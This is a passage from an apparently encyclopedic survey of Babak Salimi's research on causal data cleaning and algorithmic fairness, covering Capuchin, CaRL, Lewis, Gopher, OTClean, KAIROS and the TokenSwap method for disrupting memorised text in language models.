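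For Adult, the label was high income. Salimi and colleagues treated attributes such as education, occupation, age and working hours as admissible, and marital status as inadmissible. The last choice reflected a flaw they had found with HypDB, that the income column can contain a whole household's income. Every repair method reduced measured discrimination for every classifier. The repairs had a similar effect to dropping gender and marital status, but with much higher accuracy. When the MaxSAT solver was given only a small fraction of the hard conditions, the partial repair removed almost 50% of the measured bias and lowered accuracy by only 1%. In most cases the bias left after repair was not statistically significant, and it generally favored women. The repairs do not correct the income column, so the result concerns the trade-off between bias and accuracy and does not show what a fair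 prediction of women's earnings would be.

For COMPAS, the label was whether the person reoffended, and the admissible attributes were age, prior convictions and the severity of the charge. Matrix factorization and independent coupling did better than MaxSAT on this dataset, because with so few admissible attributes, many rows fall into each group and the number of hard conditions becomes very large. Adult has more admissible attributes and smaller groups, which suits MaxSAT. The repair sometimes raised accuracy on COMPAS by preventing overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data.

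| Run time in seconds | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Independent coupling | 12 | 2 |
| Matrix factorization | 20 | 3 |
| MaxSAT, all conditions | 40 | 7 |
| MaxSAT, partial | 30 | 8 |

Salimi and colleagues also applied their measure to the COMPAS score itself. Among people with similar records, white defendants' odds of reoffending were 0.7 to 0.9 times those of African-American defendants, but their odds of receiving a high score were only 0.3 to 0.5 times as large. They concluded that the score was highly racially biased. The comparison relies on arrest records, which can reflect heavier policing of some groups.

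They compared Capuchin with two earlier methods for correcting training data, one by Michael Feldman and colleagues and the other by Flavio Calmon and colleagues, on simplified versions of both datasets. All the methods reduced discrimination on Adult, and Capuchin kept accuracy higher. On COMPAS, the two earlier methods equalized the overall rates but increased the measured bias between people with similar records, though not always significantly. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the earlier methods because they are designed to transform the test data as well as the training data.

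### Objections and the replies to them

Whether the data show discrimination depends on which attributes count as admissible. Treating the choice of department as admissible clears Berkeley, but someone who thinks that schools steer women away from certain subjects might not accept that treatment. Salimi and colleagues reply that the decision expresses social norms and only users can make it, so it is part of defining the problem. That is reasonable for a tool, and it makes the disputed judgment visible to others, but a dataset "repaired" by one user may still be unfair by another's standards.

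The guarantee also assumes that the classifier reproduces the relationship between the attributes and the label in its training data. Salimi and colleagues note that methods of this kind usually make this assumption, and that no repair could guarantee anything about a classifier that ignores its training data. The guarantee carries over to new data only if the protected and inadmissible attributes have the same distribution, given the admissible ones, as in the repaired data. Independent coupling preserves this distribution, so its guarantee holds if the test and training data come from the same population. MaxSAT and matrix factorization preserve it only approximately, although they balanced accuracy and fairness better in the tests. Salimi and colleagues left the problem of unrepresentative training data to future work.

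Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard even for a single independence condition, so Capuchin uses existing solvers and approximations. It can also split a table into chunks and process them in parallel, because each combination of admissible values can be repaired separately. With MaxSAT, splitting the Adult dataset saved time even on a single processor core, because the solver is much more efficient on small inputs.

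### How the repairs fared in later comparisons

Salimi also co-authored a broader test with Islam, Fariha, Alexandra Meliou and others. *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2021), which appeared at SIGMOD in 2022, compared 18 variants of 13 methods on Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset. Both versions of Capuchin tested, MaxSAT and matrix factorization, reduced the total causal effect of the protected attribute on all three datasets. Methods without a causal basis changed it unpredictably and often increased it. Total effect includes influence through admissible attributes, so it is not quite what Capuchin targets. Islam and colleagues note, though, that women's lower pay due to education and occupation may be a bias worth removing.

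No method did best on every measure, and the causal methods were much slower than most others that correct training data. Unusually, the MaxSAT version became faster as the number of attributes grew. Methods that correct training data were also sensitive to the choice of classifier and to data errors. When the team corrupted the COMPAS records of 50% of African-Americans and 10% of others, most of these methods lost 5 to 10% of their accuracy.

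Researchers without ties to Salimi have kept his criterion but criticized the repairs. *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) argues that enforcing only conditional independence can distort other relationships in the data, produce implausible records and scale poorly. In its example, employers hire men for manual labor more often than equally strong women. A repair could remove the link between gender and hiring by altering the records so that all the women are weak and all the men strong. The CausalPre system also aims at justifiable fairness, but tries to preserve the other relationships in the data. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) credits Salimi and colleagues as the first to formalize fairness-aware database repair, and extends justifiable fairness to data in which some attributes are missing. It also cites OTClean, a later system by Alireza Pirhadi,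 Salimi and others that limits how far a repair distorts the data.

### Causal Relational Learning

Capuchin, HypDB and most other causal methods work on a single table whose rows describe separate people or flights. They assume that treating one unit does not affect another's outcome. Linked data often breaks this assumption. If reviewers favor authors from prestigious universities, one author's affiliation can raise the score of a joint paper, which benefits every co-author. Joining all the tables into one hides these links. *Causal Relational Learning* (2020) addresses the problem with a language called CaRL. Salimi wrote the paper with Harsh Parikh, Moe Kayali, Sudeepa Roy, Lise Getoor and Suciu, and the team came from the University of Washington, Duke University and the University of California, Santa Cruz.

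In CaRL, the user writes causal assumptions as short rules, such as:

Score[S] ⇐ Prestige[A] WHERE Author(A, S)

This rule means that the prestige of A's institution may influence the score of submission S whenever A is an author of S. CaRL applies the rule to every author and paper in the database, producing a large causal graph with a separate node for each paper's score and each author's prestige. It uses the graph to determine which other attributes to adjust for, such as the authors' qualifications.

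Papers have different numbers of authors, so CaRL summarizes each group, for example by its size and average. It then builds a single table with one row per unit, so analysts can use ordinary regression or matching. CaRL can also separate the effect of an author's own prestige from that of collaborators' prestige. The results depend on correct rules, on summaries that keep enough information, and on the same causal mechanism applying to every paper.

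The main test used 2,075 submissions by 4,490 authors to ten computer science conferences and workshops between 2017 and 2019. About half went through double-blind review, which hides authors' names from reviewers, and the rest through single-blind review, which does not. Prestige was significantly correlated with scores under both systems. After adjustment, it had a significant effect only under single-blind review, where an author's own prestige mattered more than their collaborators' prestige. Salimi and colleagues note that controlled experiments also suggest that double-blind review reduces bias toward prestigious institutions.

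The true effect is unknown in real data, so they also generated artificial reviews in which prestige had an effect of exactly 1 under single-blind review. CaRL's estimates ranged from 1.01 to 1.12, depending on how it summarized the groups, while a standard method applied to one joined table gave 0.54.

They also used hospital records. In one database, 15.5% of uninsured patients died, compared with 9.8% of insured patients, but the estimated effect of lacking insurance was only 0.5 percentage points. Salimi and colleagues conclude that caregivers do not treat the uninsured differently, and that the raw gap arises because uninsured patients tend to delay going to hospital until their condition is severe. But lacking insurance may cause that delay, so the small estimate covers care after admission, not the full effect of insurance on survival.

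## UC San Diego: explaining decisions and handling flawed data, to 2026

By June 2021, Salimi had moved to UC San Diego, where he is an assistant professor in the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute and an affiliate of the Department of Computer Science and Engineering. He teaches data management for analytics in the university's Master of Data Science program. Salimi writes that people can trust data-driven decisions only if the underlying data is reliable, accessible and well organized. He says his group builds tools to help decision-makers interpret data, not to replace their judgment.

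Salimi's first major paper at UC San Diego starts with an algorithm's decision that someone wants explained, rather than with a dataset, as HypDB and Capuchin do.

### Lewis: why an algorithm decided as it did

*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) presents a system called Lewis. It is named after the philosopher David Lewis, who analyzed causation through counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened if something had been different. The system uses records of an algorithm's inputs and decisions, together with a causal graph of the attributes, and does not examine the algorithm's internal workings.

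Suppose an attribute X can have a more favorable value x or a less favorable value x′. Lewis calculates two main scores:

- The *necessity score* applies to people who have x and received a positive decision. It is the probability that the decision would have been negative if they had had x′.
- The *sufficiency score* applies to people who have x′ and received a negative decision. It is the probability that the decision would have been positive if they had had x.

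In the paper's loan example, an algorithm rejects an applicant called Maeve. If she had wanted the loan for furniture, she would have had a 28% chance of approval. Another applicant, Irrfan, gets a loan, but with a worse credit history he would have had a 53% chance of rejection.

Such questions are harder to answer than those about interventions in Salimi's earlier papers. An intervention on savings gives the approval rate if everyone had high savings, whereas the sufficiency score concerns only people with low savings whom the algorithm rejected. In general, data and a causal graph determine only bounds on the scores. Galhotra and colleagues obtain exact values by assuming monotonicity, which means that improving an attribute never turns an approval into a rejection.

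Suppose a lender approves 40 of 100 applicants with low savings and 70 of 100 similar applicants with high savings, and there is no confounding. Higher savings would then raise approvals in the first group from 40 to 70. Under monotonicity, meaning that higher savings never turn an approval into a rejection, 30 of the 60 rejected applicants in that group would have been approved with high savings, so the sufficiency score is 50%. Likewise, 30 of the 70 approved applicants with high savings would have been rejected with low savings, so the necessity score is about 43%.

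Lewis also recommends what a rejected applicant could change. The user specifies which attributes the applicant can change and how difficult each change is, and Lewis searches for the least difficult combination whose sufficiency score reaches a chosen threshold. Galhotra and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known causal equations, generating recommendations for 1,000 rejected cases with a threshold of 0.9. Every recommendation met the threshold with the least difficult changes possible.

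The artificial data also showed how Lewis differs from SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. Age and sex influenced the credit score only through savings and the status of the applicant's bank account. SHAP gave age and sex scores close to zero, while Lewis detected their indirect influence. On real data nobody knows the true counterfactuals, so the team could only check whether the explanations agreed with earlier studies and common sense. In Lewis's explanations of the COMPAS risk scores, for example, additional prior crimes counted more heavily against Black defendants than against white defendants.

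Mild violations of monotonicity changed the estimates by less than 5%. The causal graph matters more. Without one, Lewis assumes no confounding, and its scores measure only how decisions vary among otherwise similar people. Galhotra and colleagues point out that most rival methods rely on assumptions at least as strong.

### Gopher: which training data made a model biased

An explanation of this kind may tell a developer that gender affected a prediction, but not what in the training data taught the model to use it. Salimi, Romila Pradhan, Jiongli Zhu and Boris Glavic designed Gopher to find the responsible rows. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, define the "causal responsibility" of a set of training rows as

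(bias of the original model − bias of a model trained without those rows) / bias of the original model.

A value of 0.5 means that removing the rows halves the bias. This quantity also differs from the responsibility of a tuple in Salimi's doctoral work.

Gopher looks for groups that a short description can capture, such as women aged 45 or over, because a list of several hundred rows would not explain much. It ranks the groups by how much removing them reduces bias, relative to their size. The search begins with single conditions and combines them step by step. It drops any group below a minimum size, and keeps a combination only if removing it reduces bias more than removing either of the groups that formed it.

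Retraining the model for every candidate group would take too long. Gopher instead uses influence functions, which use the slope and curvature of the training error to estimate how the model would change if certain rows counted for less. The simplest version adds up the effects of individual rows, but Gopher uses a more accurate one that accounts for overlap between the effects of similar rows.

One test of Gopher used 1,000 German credit records, on which a logistic regression model favored older applicants. Women aged 45 or over made up 5% of the training data, and removing them cut the bias by 55.2%. Most of the older people in the groups Gopher identified were labeled "low risk". The search took 18 seconds.

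The method worked less well for a neural network trained on the Adult census data. The influence functions greatly underestimated the effect of removing rows, and the top-ranked group accounted for only 12% of the bias. The ranking can also miss a broad problem. Removing all married people would have eliminated almost all the bias, but they make up about 47% of the data, so Gopher ranked that group too low to report. Yet marital status had led Salimi to the dataset's main flaw, its use of household income.

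Gopher can also suggest changing rows instead of deleting them. For the German data, its suggested change turned the women aged 45 or over into men under 45 and reduced the bias by 42%. This helps a developer see what the model has learned, but it doesn't correct the data, since nothing suggests that the original ages and genders were wrong.

### The CAREER project: bias as a problem of data quality

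O'Merry (2024), in *Babak Salimi Receives NSF CAREER Award*, reports that the US National Science Foundation chose Salimi for its CAREER award, which is for early-career faculty. The award funds the project "Causal Modeling for Data Quality and Bias Mitigation". The project's hypothesis is that many problems blamed on algorithms come from the data they use, and that researchers can treat bias as a failure of data consistency, completeness or accuracy.

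The first part of the project develops ways to clean data so that it satisfies statistical constraints, and the second aims to correct several kinds of bias within one framework. The third measures the uncertainty that remains when nobody can recover the correct data. The fourth traces unexpected results back to how the data was collected and prepared, as Gopher does.

Another of Gopher's tests shows a difficulty with this view. It used records of 72,548 people whom New York police had stopped, and the model had to predict whom the police would frisk. Such records can be complete and accurate and still reflect police discrimination, so calling them flawed requires a separate standard for what the data should look like. In Capuchin, the user sets that standard by choosing the admissible attributes.

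### OTClean: repairing values instead of rows

In *OTClean*, Pirhadi, Moslemi and colleagues (2024) enforce conditional independence by changing the values inside tuples, rather than adding and deleting tuples as Capuchin does. They argue that a repair for machine learning should preserve the data's overall distribution. The team included Mostafa Milani at the University of Western Ontario and Alexander Cloninger, a colleague of Salimi's at San Diego.

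The method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total change. The user sets a penalty for changing one record into another, so that a small change in age, for example, can carry a lower penalty than a large one. OTClean then searches for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that makes the data satisfy the independence condition.

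A small example has four records with attributes (X, Y, Z): (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and two copies of (1, 1, 0). Y and Z should be independent, but Z is 1 in half of the records with Y = 0 and in none with Y = 1. Changing one copy of (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1) makes them independent by altering a single value. Capuchin would have to delete one tuple and add another to produce the same table. A fixed rule can't change only one of the copies, because it treats identical records the same way. OTClean therefore learns probabilities, in this case changing each (1, 1, 0) record half the time, which gives approximately the right result in a large dataset.

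For fairness, Pirhadi and colleagues also changed which variables must be independent. Capuchin makes the label independent of the protected and inadmissible attributes, given the admissible ones. OTClean instead changes only the inadmissible attributes, making them independent of the protected attribute given the admissible ones. On the Adult data, a model can then still use marital status to predict income, apart from its link to gender.

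Finding the best repair exactly is impractical for large problems, so OTClean uses a faster approximation. It alternates between finding a way to move the data toward a target distribution with little change and adjusting the target to satisfy the condition. The second step is a form of the matrix factorization in Capuchin.

On Adult and COMPAS, models trained on data repaired by OTClean were at least as fair as those trained on Capuchin's repairs, and ranked cases more accurately. OTClean was slower, taking 1,229 seconds on Adult, compared with 66 to 700 for the versions of Capuchin. The COMPAS results are not directly comparable with those in the Capuchin paper, because Pirhadi and colleagues treated age and prior convictions as inadmissible, whereas Salimi's earlier team had treated both as admissible.

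OTClean also applies to ordinary data errors. In a dataset of 1,728 cars, the team added errors that created a false link between a car's number of doors and its overall rating. Models trained on the damaged data became less accurate as the errors increased, while models trained on the cleaned data stayed close in accuracy to those trained on the original data. Cleaning helped less when a value's chance of being missing depended on the value itself.

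### KAIROS: what a training example is worth

OTClean requires the user to know which independence condition the data should satisfy. KAIROS instead requires a small set of clean examples, and scores each training example by whether it makes the training data more or less like them. In *KAIROS*, Zhu, Prashant and colleagues (2025) say these scores could help price datasets and meet legal standards for training data, and cite the European Union's AI Act.

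One established approach, Data Shapley, applies the Shapley value to training examples, but it requires training a model many times. A faster method called LAVA uses optimal transport to measure how each example affects the distance between the training data and the clean set. Zhu and colleagues show that LAVA's shortcuts can put examples in the wrong order. They replace its distance with another, the maximum mean discrepancy, for which the effect of an example has a simple formula:

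score = average similarity to the clean examples − average similarity to the other training examples.

An example scores well if it resembles the clean data more than it resembles the rest of the training data. To detect wrong labels, KAIROS adds a second term that compares each label with the prediction of a classifier trained on the clean data.

The exact value of an example is the change in distance when it alone is removed. KAIROS identified 99 of the 100 most valuable examples by this measure, and LAVA identified 60. Zhu and colleagues also corrupted 20% of the examples in four image and text datasets, altering either the content or the labels. Most of these tests used 10,000 training examples and only 300 clean ones. KAIROS ranked first of five methods at finding the corrupted examples in six of the eight tests and second in the other two.

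When new data arrives, KAIROS updates its existing scores instead of starting again. This made it 50 times faster than LAVA when 10,000 images arrived in batches of 100.

The reliability of the scores depends on the quality of the clean set. If that set contains few examples of a rare but legitimate kind of record, KAIROS may give accurate records of that kind low scores. Deleting low-scoring data would then make the training set less representative.

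### Data that nobody can fully correct

Several other San Diego papers address cases where the correct data is unavailable. In 2023, Salimi, Zhu, Sainyam Galhotra and Nazanin Sabri studied fair prediction under selection bias, which arises when the people in a dataset do not represent the population. In 2024 and 2025, Salimi, Zhu, Glavic and others examined how uncertainty about the data carries over to models and their predictions.

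### TokenSwap: disrupting memorized text

Large language models present a related problem, because the people who use them usually cannot change the training data. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. They sometimes reproduce long passages of their training data, including copyrighted text. In *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLMs*, Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi (2025) propose TokenSwap, which interrupts such passages without retraining the model or changing its parameters.

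TokenSwap runs a second, much smaller model alongside the large one. Small models memorize far less but are good at predicting common grammatical words such as "the" and "in". TokenSwap uses the small model's probabilities for these words and the large model's for all others.

TokenSwap rescales the small model's probabilities for the grammatical words so that their total matches the large model's. Suppose there were only two such words, and the large model gave them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, while the small model gave them 0.2 each. TokenSwap would double the small model's figures to 0.4 each. The large model's strong preference for the first word, which may come from a memorized passage, would disappear.

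One different word can be enough to lead the large model away from the passage, and a long passage offers many opportunities for this. Prashant and colleagues prove that the probability of reproducing a memorized passage of l tokens is at most

e^(−γ(1 − β)l),

where γ is the share of grammatical words in typical text and β measures how predictable the choice among them is. If γ were 0.25 and β were 0.6, the limit for 100 tokens would be e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The argument treats each grammatical word as a separate chance to break the sequence and assumes that the small model has not memorized the passage too.

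For a severe test, the team trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on the same 2,000 passages 50 times so that it would memorize them. They compared TokenSwap with CP-Fuse, which combines two large models. CP-Fuse works best when the two models share no training data, which ordinary users can rarely arrange.

| Passages reproduced exactly | Stories | Mathematical abstracts |
|---|---|---|
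| No protection | 83.35% | 93.55% |
| CP-Fuse, overlapping training data | 49.15% | 47.10% |
| CP-Fuse, separate training data | 0.00% | 0.10% |
| TokenSwap | 0.10% | 1.80% |

Prashant and colleagues report that TokenSwap reduced memorized text in the output of two widely used models, Pythia-6.9b and Llama-3-8b, by up to tenfold, with little effect on other tasks. The method needs access to the large model's token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides, and it may need a different list of words for computer code. The large model also still contains the memorized text, so anyone who can run it without TokenSwap can extract that text.

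### Collaborators and recognition

According to *Publications*, the TokenSwap paper was a spotlight presentation at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. KAIROS also appeared there. Parjanya Prashant worked on both papers, and Zhu worked on KAIROS, Gopher and the papers on selection bias and uncertain data.

Galhotra and Sudeepa Roy, who had worked on CaRL, joined Salimi and Amir Gilad to create HypeR, a system that uses causal models to answer "what-if" and "how-to" questions about a database. According to the list, HypeR received an honorable mention in SIGMOD's 2022 award for the best artifact, meaning the software and data that accompany a paper. Roy also worked with Salimi, Seyedeh Baharan Khatami and others on estimating causal effects in networks.

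Salimi has worked with Brit Youngmann and Michael Cafarella on obtaining the causal knowledge that many of these systems require. Their 2023 papers cover explaining confounding and integrating data for causal analysis. They and others, including Anna Zeng, published a method for summarizing causal graphs in 2025.
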